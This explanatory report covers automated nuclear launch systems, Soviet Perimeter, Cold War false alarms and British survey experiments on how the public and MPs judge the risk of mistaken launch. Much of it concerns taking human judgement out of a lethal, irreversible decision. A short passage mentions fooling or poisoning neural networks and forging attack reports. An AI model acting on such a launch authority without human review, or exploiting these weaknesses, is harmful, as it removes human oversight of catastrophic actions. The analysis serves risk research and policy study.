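# Public expectations of accidental nuclear launch by automated systems, and the Cold War false alarms

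## How a nuclear launch is decided, and what automation would change

An accidental nuclear launch is the use of nuclear weapons by mistake, when the event meant to trigger them has not happened. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built an early-warning system of satellites, radars and computers to detect and report a missile attack. Several times these systems reported attacks that nobody had made, and people in the chain of command recognised the errors before anyone launched a missile. An automated launch system would take those people out of the chain, because it is a computer system that, once switched on, can launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) use a similar definition in *Delegating Destruction*, their study of nuclear threats. They report that the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France have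 all made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that Russia has not. How a launch works now affects both whether a computer in control would fire when nobody has attacked and whether ordinary people expect it to.

### From the sensor to the launch crew

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Both countries have kept the option of launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before any land. Podvig (2006) explains the reasoning in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*. Missiles that leave before the attacker's warheads arrive cannot be lost on the ground, so retaliation is assured, and a state that can count on retaliating has less reason to strike first. But everything from detection to lift-off has to fit into the half hour.

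*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute how the United States would decide how to respond to a Russian attack. The sequence starts with NORAD, the joint American and Canadian organisation that watches for air and missile attack, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust plume and transmit the data to the warning centres |
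| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
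| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the Pentagon war room the chosen option and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The war room transmits a short launch order containing the unlock codes |
| 20–22 | Crews check that the order is genuine, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

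The president has about seven minutes of this to decide. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear dangers, puts it at two or three minutes at best. Nobody can give a firm figure because it depends on how much time is left after detection, assessment and transmission. Little time can be saved after the decision. A 1975 RAND report, cited in a National Security Archive (2019) history drawn from declassified documents, estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The president also can't count on much advice. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, both in exercises and in real events.

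Russia has even less time. American submarines can fire missiles from close to Russian territory that arrive in about 15 minutes or less, and Russia's radars are near the targets they protect, so they detect missiles late. Podvig estimates that in most scenarios the United States would have confirmation from satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact, while Russia might have it only 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. He concludes that Soviet planners assumed an attack would come only in a crisis, when they could raise readiness beforehand, and that Russian forces do not rely on launch on warning in peacetime.

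### False alarms, missed attacks and the second sensor

Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and radars detect radio waves reflected off the missile itself. Sunlight glinting off high clouds can look like a rocket plume on an infrared sensor, as it did in the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, but it produces no radar echo of a missile. Operators in both countries therefore look for the same event on both kinds of sensor, a practice known as dual phenomenology. In Blair's sequence, radar data arrive only after the president's briefing has begun, so the first part of the briefing relies on satellite data alone.

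The cross-check catches errors that arise inside one kind of sensor, but it can miss others, according to *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's analysis for the research organisation RAND. A computer that handles the warning data can fail and show missiles that neither sensor has detected. Both sensors can also detect a real rocket launched for a harmless purpose. Errors can also occur later, when launch orders are sent. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

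A warning system can report an attack that is not taking place (a false alarm, or false positive) or fail to report a real one (a missed attack, or false negative). Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined Strategic Command's internal rules for missile warning, which date from 2011. According to the rules, the rate of erroneous reports can be adjusted but not reduced to zero.

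In an invented example, a computer scores every flash of heat by its resemblance to a missile plume. Scores for harmless flashes follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and scores for real launches follow one with an average of 3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The computer raises the alarm whenever a score exceeds an adjustable threshold *t*. A harmless flash then causes a false alarm with probability 1 − Φ(*t*), and a real launch goes unreported with probability Φ(*t* − 3), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

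| Threshold | False alarm, per harmless flash | Missed attack, per real launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Adding a second sensor improves this tradeoff. If two sensors each use the threshold of 1.5, err independently, and must agree before the alarm sounds, false alarms fall to about 0.4% and missed attacks rise to 13%. A single sensor strict enough to match that false-alarm rate would miss about 35% of attacks. But the improvement disappears if the same problem misleads both sensors, such as a fault in a shared computer or a real rocket that isn't part of an attack.

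Setting the threshold means choosing which error is worse, and American planners have chosen differently for different purposes. Hayes shows that for short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, they want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, since the troops have very little time to react. For an attack on the United States itself, they demand unambiguous warning because the response might be nuclear. Launch policy involves a similar choice. Barrett distinguishes launch on warning from "launch under attack", which also means firing before the warheads disable the command system but first requires evidence from more independent sensors. All else equal, launch under attack carries less risk of acting on a false alarm, but waiting for the extra evidence uses up some of the available minutes.

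### Warning, advice and launch

Computers already do much of this work, so it matters which part of the chain a proposal would automate. Warning was the first part to be automated. Software picks out possible launches from the background, estimates where the missiles are heading and sends the result to the command centres, while people decide whether to believe it. At the American stations that warn forces abroad, according to Hayes, an operator must also take two separate actions to send a missile report in peacetime, though a site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis.

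With automated advice, a computer would also help the leader to choose. A study of presidential decision time by IDA, an American defence research institute, suggests a mild version, in which better tools would present critical information to the president. A stronger version would recommend a response. The president would still decide, but with seven minutes might do little more than approve the recommendation. The chief worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

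Automated launch would remove the human decision. The steps between the fourth and twentieth minutes in Blair's table would take almost no time, and people would lose every chance to say that the report looks wrong. The software would not have to be sophisticated. Schwartz and Horowitz distinguish fixed rules, which programmers write in advance, from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in training data, and an automated launcher could use either.

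An automated launcher's trigger matters at least as much as its sophistication. If the trigger is a sensor report of incoming missiles, the system is launch on warning without the president, and any false alarm that passes its tests causes a launch. If the trigger is nuclear explosions on home soil, most of the errors described above could not set off the launcher by themselves, because faulty warning computers and sunlight glinting off clouds do not shake the ground as an explosion would.

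Detecting explosions can also produce false alarms. Barrett cites estimates that asteroids explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least one kiloton of TNT about eight times a year, and at least 20 kilotons about once a year. When one exploded over the central Pacific in October 1990, American satellites registered a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took months to establish what it was. Terrorists or a third country could also set off a real bomb, and the sensors would not show whose it was. A state that waits for explosions also needs missiles and communications that can survive the first ones. Russia may have chosen to wait anyway. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a website that tracks the country's arsenal, quotes a Russian account in which commanders use the warning time to prepare a strike but can order it only after the first nuclear explosions on their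 territory.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, or Dead Hand, is the nearest historical case to an automated launch system. It was a semi-automated Soviet system that used explosions as its trigger and was meant to ensure retaliation if a nuclear strike had killed the leadership. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), an article based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated Perimeter, dates the idea to the 1970s and describes a full test on 13 November 1984.

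Perimeter did nothing until someone switched it on. In Blair's account, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, would do this in a crisis by sending a special radio station a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The system then followed a short series of if/then rules, according to a *Wired* account quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system tested whether any communication link to the General Staff's war room still worked. A working link meant that commanders might still be alive to give the order. If no link worked, Schwartz and Horowitz write, authority to launch passed to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

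That officer kept the final decision but would have had little to base it on. Barrett notes that the bunker would have shown almost nothing beyond the two indications that had just activated the officer's role, an explosion and a lost connection. If the officer ordered a launch, command rockets would take off and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, transmit the firing order directly to missiles in silos and on mobile launchers, without any action by local crews. In the 1984 test of this step, a rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

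The secrecy of such a system puzzled Western analysts, since a threat can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. Barrett suggests that the system may have served mainly to reassure Soviet generals. If they trusted that retaliation would follow even after their own deaths, they had less need to strike first or to launch on warning.

Accounts disagree about how much the human in the bunker mattered. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated", which would make Perimeter an automated launch system in all but name. Barrett and Schwartz and Horowitz describe an officer with a real choice. They also disagree about how much of it the Soviet Union put into service. Blair's 1993 article has the system on combat alert at all times, yet Barrett cites a book that Blair published two years later for the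 view that the Soviet Union deployed it only partially, and other analysts for the view that deployment went further. Outsiders have little to settle this with. The engineer Yarynich, who helped to build Perimeter, worried that talking about it put him at risk, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

Perimeter's present state is no clearer. A Russian news agency covering an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired missile-forces general, announced the system's modernisation in a headline, which the blog Russian Defense Policy translated. That is thin evidence, and in January 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz wrote only that the system may still be active in some form. The United States prepared for the same contingency with people instead of sensors. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, it authorised some commanders to retaliate if they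 lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Some scholars have since proposed an American Dead Hand.

### Accident, disobedience and mistaken belief

Nuclear missiles could be launched without an enemy attack in several ways, and only some of them are accidents. In an unauthorised launch, people with access to the weapons, such as a submarine crew, deliberately fire them without permission. A leader might also order a strike because a false alarm has convinced them that missiles are coming. That order is deliberate and authorised, but it rests on a mistaken belief. In an accidental launch in the strict sense, nobody chooses to fire, as when a fault in the command system sends the signal. Podvig, like many other writers, also calls the leader's mistake "accidental".

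Automation would change the kind of launch a false alarm can cause. Today, a false alarm can lead to war only if it first persuades a person that the attack is real. If the same alarm were connected to an automated launcher, it would cause an accidental launch without anyone judging whether the attack was real. Perimeter falls between the two, according to accounts in which its officer has a real choice about whether to launch.

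Podvig considers false warnings the hardest of these dangers to guard against. A malfunction or a rogue crew produces a sequence of events unlike that of a real attack, so engineers can anticipate and block it, but a convincing false warning sets off the same steps as a real attack. A computer that launched missiles on such a warning would be working as designed, so a check for malfunctions would not stop it.

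## What the British public and members of parliament expected in survey experiments

In three survey experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British citizens and members of parliament (MPs) how likely nuclear weapons were to be used by mistake in a crisis. In one version of the crisis, Russia's president controlled its nuclear weapons. In the other, a computer did. In the first study, the public put the chance of mistaken use over 13 percentage points higher when the computer was in control. MPs gave almost the same estimate for both versions.

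Schwartz and Horowitz mainly wanted to know whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable and its target more willing to back down. Before collecting any data, they also registered a prediction that people would expect more accidents from an automated system. They thought the novelty of the technology, well-known computer failures and frightening films would outweigh automation bias, which could have the opposite effect.

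### One crisis, two versions of the threat

In the story, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, with Russia controlling much of the east but not Kyiv. Vladimir Putin is still president, and Russia still has a large nuclear arsenal. Schwartz and Horowitz specified these details so that respondents would not imagine them differently in the two versions. Otherwise, someone who read that Russia had automated its launchers might have assumed that it was also stronger or more desperate, and answered on that basis.

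All respondents first read a story containing a vague warning, which served as a baseline. In it, Putin told NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, and added that Russia's early-warning radars and satellites could detect such an attack. He mentioned nuclear weapons only in an alternative version of the story, which respondents read next. The published article focuses on this second version and mentions the vaguer threat only in a footnote.

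In the explicit threat, Putin said that Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries. It would do so at the first sign that NATO had crossed his red line by using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In the first study, about half the respondents read that Putin himself would make the final decision and that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. The others read that the response would be "completely automated" and that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. They also read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, and that the intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on.

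This imaginary launcher acts on a sensor report alone, so it works more like launch on warning without a president than like Perimeter. Its trigger is also far more ordinary than a nuclear attack. Military aircraft take off every day, and the sensors would have to distinguish a deployment against Russian forces from an exercise or patrol. A respondent who thought this through had good reason to expect mistakes from this machine, and might have expected fewer from one that launched only after nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

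Schwartz and Horowitz then asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO did not cross the red line. This includes a strike that Putin orders because of a false alarm, which is not an accidental launch in the strict sense. The broad question suits the comparison, because a false alarm causes the same destruction whether a president or a computer acts on it. But the answers don't show whether respondents had in mind, say, a sensor error, a software fault or a hacker.

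Two other questions measured the threat's credibility and effectiveness. For credibility, respondents estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. For effectiveness, they rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they would support or oppose Britain joining such strikes, with stronger opposition taken to mean a more effective threat.

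### The three samples

In September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 800 UK citizens for Study 1 through Prolific, an online survey platform, using quotas to match the census on sex, age and ethnicity. The sample was not random, and people who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with computers than the average citizen. If so, the sample might understate how much the wider public distrusts an automated launcher.

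Schwartz and Horowitz ran Study 2 in February 2024 with about 1,060 citizens from the same platform. They made one change to the wording, removing the sentence that gave the final decision to a computer rather than Putin, along with the matching sentence that gave it to Putin in the other version. They worried that the first sentence was too strong, since a real system might well include some way for people to override it. Respondents in the automated group still read that the response was completely automated, but they were not told explicitly that no human would have the final decision, so the two versions differed less sharply than in Study 1.

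Study 3 used this milder wording with 117 MPs, whom the polling company YouGov surveyed in October 2024. Their party makeup was fairly close to that of the House of Commons. About 67% were Labour, compared with 61% of all MPs, and 18% were Conservative, compared with 18.6%. Each MP read both explicit threats, in random order, and answered the questions after each, whereas each member of the public had read only one.

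| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Sentence giving a computer the final decision | Included | Removed | Removed |
| Explicit threats each person read | One | One | Both |
| Chance of mistaken use, automated compared with human control | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |
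| Threat credibility, automated compared with human control | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Threat effectiveness, automated compared with human control | Greater | Greater, but not significant | Greater; support for crossing the red line about 9 points lower |

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, by convention less than one time in twenty.

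### Accident estimates

In Study 1, automation substantially raised the public's expectation of an accident, by over 13 percentage points. The text of the article gives only this difference and not how likely the public thought an accident was, so the rise could have been from 10% to 23% or from 50% to 63%. The effect also appeared in Study 2, which used milder wording, though the text does not give its size there. Schwartz and Horowitz report that all their main results held in Study 2 except the one on threat effectiveness.

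With Putin in control, MPs on average saw a 26.3% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even though NATO had not crossed the red line. With the computer in control, the average was 28.2%. MPs therefore saw a high risk in both cases and thought the automated launcher about as dangerous as Putin. The average difference across individual MPs was 1.6 points, slightly less than the 1.9-point gap between the two averages, perhaps because a few MPs answered for only one version.

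These estimates may be too high, because people asked for the probability of a rare and frightening event often give a round number well above what they would bet on. The comparison between versions still holds if people overestimate by about as much in both, but the 28% figure is poor evidence that MPs would plan for mistaken nuclear use in more than a quarter of such crises.

### Credibility and willingness to back down

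In Study 1, automation added 12.3 points to the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat. Making the threat explicit rather than vague also had a large effect. After the vague warning, 35% of respondents thought Russia would more likely than not use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind.

Automation also made the public more cautious. In Study 1, 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin was in control. Overall support for crossing it stayed between 42% and 47%, which Schwartz and Horowitz attribute to Britain's treaty obligation to Estonia and some respondents' suspicion that Russia was bluffing. In Study 2, the difference in effectiveness was in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

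MPs, by contrast, put the chance of Russia carrying out its threat at about 39% whether the threat was automated or human-controlled, yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when it was automated. Their support fell by only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for a novel system that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters when a computer was in control. Greater fear of accidents can't explain much of the change, because the MPs' accident estimates moved little.

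In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay for a wider readership, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe the effects on credibility and effectiveness as "meaningful but modest" and point out that many respondents did not change their views. The essay reports that credibility rose by over 13 points among the public, while the article reports 12.3 points for Study 1. The larger figure may come from Study 2, because the essay describes the public sample as over 1,000 people. The essay discusses the danger of malfunction but leaves out the survey result on accidents.

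### Fear of accidents or general alarm

Automation raised the public's estimates of mistaken use and threatened use by almost the same amount. Respondents may have found the automated version more frightening and given higher numbers on every question about nuclear weapons. If so, the 13-point increase would reflect their alarm, and the word "mistake" in the question would have had little effect on their answers.

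Some evidence in Study 1 counts against a general rise in alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz also asked how threatening respondents considered Russia, whether Britain should spend more on its armed forces and whether it should give up its nuclear weapons. Automation made no significant difference to any of these answers, although greater alarm should at least have made Russia seem more threatening. But any nuclear threat already made Russia seem very threatening and left support for disarmament low, so the answers had little room to change further and the questions could have missed a real rise in alarm.

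The two estimates may also rise together because one partly contains the other. If Russia might launch by mistake while NATO stays back, it might do so after NATO crosses the line too. Let *a* be the chance of mistaken use and *d* the chance that crossing the line brings a nuclear strike when no mistake has already done so. The chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons after NATO crosses the line is then

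*c* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *d*.

Suppose respondents put *a* at 30% under human control and 43% under automation, and *d* at 35% in both cases. Then *c* rises from 54.5% to about 63%, even though respondents find the deliberate threat no more credible under automation. With these invented figures, fear of accidents alone would produce about two-thirds of the 12.3-point rise in credibility.

The MPs' averages fit the same formula. With Putin in control, 26.3% for *a* and 38.5% for *c* imply that *d* is about 17%. With the computer in control, *d* is about 15%. Few people answer surveys this consistently, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the two questions were not independent measures for either group. It also suggests that when the accident estimate stayed flat, as it did among MPs, there was less reason for the credibility estimate to rise.

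Schwartz and Horowitz interpret the accident result as a lack of trust that the technology will work as intended. That can only be part of the explanation, because an unreliable computer should sometimes launch when NATO has done nothing and sometimes fail to launch when NATO has attacked. The public expected more launches in both situations. In terms of the adjustable detector described earlier, the public's answers describe a launcher with a lower threshold, not one that is worse at telling real attacks from harmless events.

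The public may have given these answers because they saw Putin as a restraint on the system. He might hesitate to start a nuclear war after a real NATO strike, and he might also doubt a false report of one. A computer would do neither, so removing him makes a launch more likely in both cases. If so, respondents were considering the effect of removing a human and did not need to assume that the machine was faulty.

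Two further questions would help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask how likely the system is to fail to launch after a real NATO strike. People who distrust the technology should rate this as more likely for the computer, and people who think Putin would restrain a launch should rate it as less likely. Researchers could also ask about something the nuclear launch system does not control, such as Russian use of chemical weapons. If automation raised that estimate by 13 points as well, general alarm would be the better explanation.

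### One country, one adversary and one kind of machine

All the respondents were British, and the system was always Russian. Comparing the two versions removes any distrust of Russia that applies equally to both, but people may also distrust Russian software in particular. They might expect an American or British system to make fewer mistakes, or no more than they expect from people. The studies can't show whether this is true, because no respondent judged a system from their own side.

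Respondents also judged the system from the position of its likely victims, during a crisis that an aggressor had started. People might be more tolerant of a machine like Perimeter, which would act only after a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz say that future research should check whether their findings extend beyond crises.

Besides changing who makes the decision, the automated version named artificial intelligence and gave the early-warning systems direct control of the trigger. Schwartz and Horowitz had listed the errors of chatbots such as ChatGPT among their reasons for expecting a rise in accident estimates, and those errors were recent news in 2023. A launcher that followed a few fixed rules could do everything the scenario describes, but no participant in the studies read about one, so we don't know whether the public would fear it as much.

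Respondents also had no reason to doubt that the system existed, because two countries' intelligence agencies had confirmed it. A real government would find it harder to prove that it had such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in their essay that no state is likely to share the system's code, and that a state might claim to have one when it doesn't. If people thought there was an even chance that Russia was bluffing and adjusted their estimates in proportion, the 13-point effect would shrink to about 6.5. The experiments therefore measured what people expect when they know an automated launcher is running, and a claim on the news would probably change their expectations less.

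### What 117 MPs can rule out

With so few MPs, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 28 points, a comparison between two groups of 400 citizens has a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of about 2 points. If the MPs had been split into groups of 58 and 59, the standard error would have been about 5 points. Having each MP judge both versions avoids much of this problem, because it cancels out differences between people who generally give high estimates and those who generally give low ones.

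Another result from the same survey gives an idea of how precise the comparison was. When the threat changed from vague to explicit with Putin in control, the MPs' estimate that Russia would carry it out rose by 3.6 points. That rise was significant at the 5% level but not at the stricter 1% level, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points. If the accident question was about as precise, with a standard error of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the MPs' accident effect is

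1.6 ± 1.96 × 2, or from about −2 to +5.5 points.

This range includes a true rise of 4 or 5 points, but an effect as large as the public's in Study 1 lies far outside it. With the same standard error, the survey had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its true size was 5.6 points or more. The result therefore does not show that MPs expected no more accidents from automation, because the survey may have been too small to detect a modest increase.

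The MPs' result should also be compared with Study 2 rather than with the 13-point effect in Study 1, because MPs never saw the sentence that gave a computer the final decision. Study 2 used the same mild wording that MPs saw and still found an effect among the public, so the change of wording cannot have removed it entirely. The strength of the evidence that the public and MPs differ depends on the size of that effect. If it was still 13 points, the gap between the two groups is about 11 points, which is much too large to be chance. If the milder wording cut it to 6 points, the gap is a little over 4 points, which chance could easily produce with these sample sizes.

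The MPs' survey also differed in form, because each MP saw both versions. Someone who has just put the chance of a mistake at 25% with Putin in control may repeat the figure for the computer to seem consistent. But seeing both versions also makes the comparison obvious, which could push the two answers apart. Schwartz and Horowitz cite earlier research in defence of such designs, and the MPs were evidently willing to change some of their answers, since their support for crossing the red line fell. If a desire for consistency explains the percentage estimates, it must have affected them much more than the answers to the policy question.

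The real gap may be smaller than it looks. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 pairs of experiments, in which elites and the public generally reacted the same way to the same information. Other researchers have found large differences between the two groups in their support for using nuclear weapons at all, but groups with different levels of support can still react alike to new information.

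### Why MPs might see it differently

If the gap is real, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith than the public in testing. A state would presumably test an automated launch system thoroughly before switching it on, and politicians may expect this to catch most faults. The short survey of MPs had no question about testing that could have confirmed this explanation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the similar gap in credibility may arise because MPs understand nuclear deterrence better, though they add that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert.

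Confidence in testing would explain a low estimate for the computer, but the gap could equally come from a high estimate for Putin. An MP who considers him reckless or badly advised might think that a computer in control would be no worse. The public's absolute estimates would help to decide between these explanations. If the public put the risk under Putin well below the MPs' 26%, then MPs distrust him more than the public does. If the two groups agreed about Putin and differed only about the computer, confidence in testing becomes a more plausible explanation.

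The public samples offer little support for the idea that knowledge explains why MPs and the public reacted differently. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether the effect of automation varied with how much people said they knew about international relations or artificial intelligence, and found no consistent pattern. If familiarity with either subject reassured people, citizens who said they knew more should have reacted more like MPs. However, people are poor judges of their own knowledge, and MPs may have learned something from their experience of government that these questions did not measure.

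Schwartz and Horowitz also infer that leaders may be slightly less hesitant to adopt automated launch systems than some people believe. The MPs' answers are only indirect evidence for this, because the MPs were estimating the risk from an enemy's system. A politician who thinks a Russian computer is no more dangerous than Putin might still think a British computer is more dangerous than a British prime minister.

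Experts seem closer to the public. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts from around the world, in which a large majority believed that emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. That risk includes not only mistaken launches but also crises that escalate uncontrollably while every machine works properly.

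## The case that automation makes accidents more likely, and the case that it does not

Whether the public or the MPs judged the risk better depends on how the errors a machine would add compare with the errors people make now. Suppose that a false alarm serious enough to reach the president occurs λ times a year on average, and that the president acts on any one of them with probability *h*. People also cause mistaken launches in other ways, for instance by sending a practice order as a real one, *u* times a year. If a leader's mistaken order counts as an accident, as it did in the survey question, human control leads to

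λ × *h* + *u*

mistaken launches a year. An automated launcher fires on every false alarm that passes its tests. If λ′ alarms a year do so, and faults or intrusions in the launcher itself cause another *m* launches, the total under automation is

λ′ + *m*.

In an invented example, a serious false alarm occurs once a decade and the president would believe one in a hundred of them. Leaving other human errors aside, that means one mistaken launch every thousand years. If the same alarms triggered a launch automatically, there would be one mistaken launch every decade. An automated system would be as safe as the president only if it rejected 99 of every 100 false alarms that now reach the president and added no faults of its own.

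Pessimists about automation think λ′ and *m* would be large, or at least that nobody could show they were small. Optimists think machines could greatly reduce false alarms, and that people are less reliable than the pessimists assume. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) sets out both cases and leaves the net effect on nuclear stability open.

### Errors that nobody foresees

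Engineers call software brittle when it works well under the conditions they planned for and fails badly outside them. In 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, whose automated flight-control software caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019 even though regulators had certified the aircraft.

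Horowitz and colleagues consider error-free software unrealistic outside very narrow uses. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's code, but this took teams of engineers, and the code had only about 500,000 lines, compared with over 20 million for the F-35 fighter. The comparison partly supports the optimists, because a launcher that follows a few if/then rules might need so little code that engineers could check all of it. But the sensors, networks and warning computers that feed the launcher would need far more code, and a launcher with perfect code would still act on false information from them.

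Horowitz and colleagues point out that there is no data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack. Analysts writing rules for an automated system would have to guess at the signs, and a machine-learning system would have no examples to learn from, so at best it could detect that something was unusual. Even correct observations might mislead it, because a country preparing to strike first can look much like one preparing to retaliate because it fears a first strike.

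The lack of data is a stronger argument against systems that try to predict an attack from an enemy's preparations than against those that detect missiles already in flight. Countries have launched thousands of test missiles and space rockets, so a computer can learn what a single launch looks like. But nobody has data on a mass attack, or on how sensors and communications would behave during one.

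The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a predictive computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and notify leaders when they would need to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted what the leaders already believed. The program's assessments then reinforced the leaders' fears, which could happen even if the computer worked correctly.

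The optimists' usual answer to unforeseen errors is testing before deployment, which Schwartz and Horowitz suggested might explain the MPs' confidence. Suppose engineers run a launcher for *n* years without connecting it to any missiles, and it never once tries to fire. If its chance of a mistaken launch is the same every year, the highest annual chance *p* that this result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is given by

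(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

If an automated system ran for 30 years without a mistaken launch, that record would rule out only annual risks above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the annual risk was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without one. The same calculation applies to people, since 60 years of missile warning without a mistaken launch rule out only annual risks above about 5%.

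Engineers can simulate far more alarms than they could observe in real operation, which is the best reply to this calculation. But a simulation covers only the faults and coincidences that someone thought to include. Horowitz and colleagues add that a good peacetime record could give leaders false confidence, because it provides almost no evidence of how the system performs in a crisis.

### Opacity, speed and intrusion

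An engineer can trace a mistake in a rule-based system to the rule that produced it. This is harder with a neural network, the most common kind of machine-learning system, because its output depends on a very large number of numerical settings that no one chose individually. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this opacity could lead to errors that would be less likely in a rule-based system like Perimeter. An opponent can also exploit it by altering input so that the network misidentifies it with high confidence, or by tampering with the training data so that the network learns the wrong thing.

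In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues knew of no full solution to these weaknesses and judged machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. The technology has improved greatly since then, so their judgement needs fresh evidence, but data on nuclear attack are still scarce.

Speed makes any of these errors harder to correct. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study, cites Johnson (2020) among the scholars who worry that machines could escalate a conflict before people have time to step in. Horowitz and colleagues explain the danger in terms of tight coupling, in which one event directly causes the next and leaves people little time or opportunity to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Prices recovered, but the damage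 from a nuclear launch could not be undone.

Designers can restore some of the time that automation removes by building in a delay. In the accounts of Perimeter that Horowitz and colleagues collected, the system waited between 15 minutes and an hour for a possible order to halt before it passed authority to the officers in the bunker. A system meant to fire before the enemy's warheads land cannot wait that long. The argument from speed therefore applies most strongly to automated launch on warning, which is roughly what the survey respondents read about.

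Hacking adds a danger that has no fixed rate, because it depends on how skilled and determined an intruder is. A third country or a terrorist group might forge an attack report to start a war between two of its enemies. Disconnecting the launcher from outside networks would help, but Horowitz and colleagues note that intruders can also reach a system physically or through the software that technicians use to maintain it. An intruder could forge a report in today's warning systems too, but a president would also have to believe it.

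### The case for fewer mistakes

Horowitz and colleagues also give reasons to think automation could make accidents less likely. Machines do not become tired or distracted, and automation has helped make airliners much safer. It could help warning officers sort through more data than they can read, and so recognise both real threats and false ones. In the command system, it could make accidents and unauthorised launches less likely and prevent orders from being garbled in transmission, which would reduce *u*, the mistakes unrelated to false alarms.

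In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz cite Cox and Williams (2021), along with Horowitz and colleagues, for the view that automated systems can be stabilising because earlier and more accurate warning would give leaders more time to consider their response. This optimism concerns warning and advice. Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including the relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing humans from decisions about nuclear use.

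People make mistakes that machines do not. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. A president with seven minutes to decide would be under at least as much stress. Comparing an automated launcher with a calm, well-informed leader therefore makes the machine look worse than it should.

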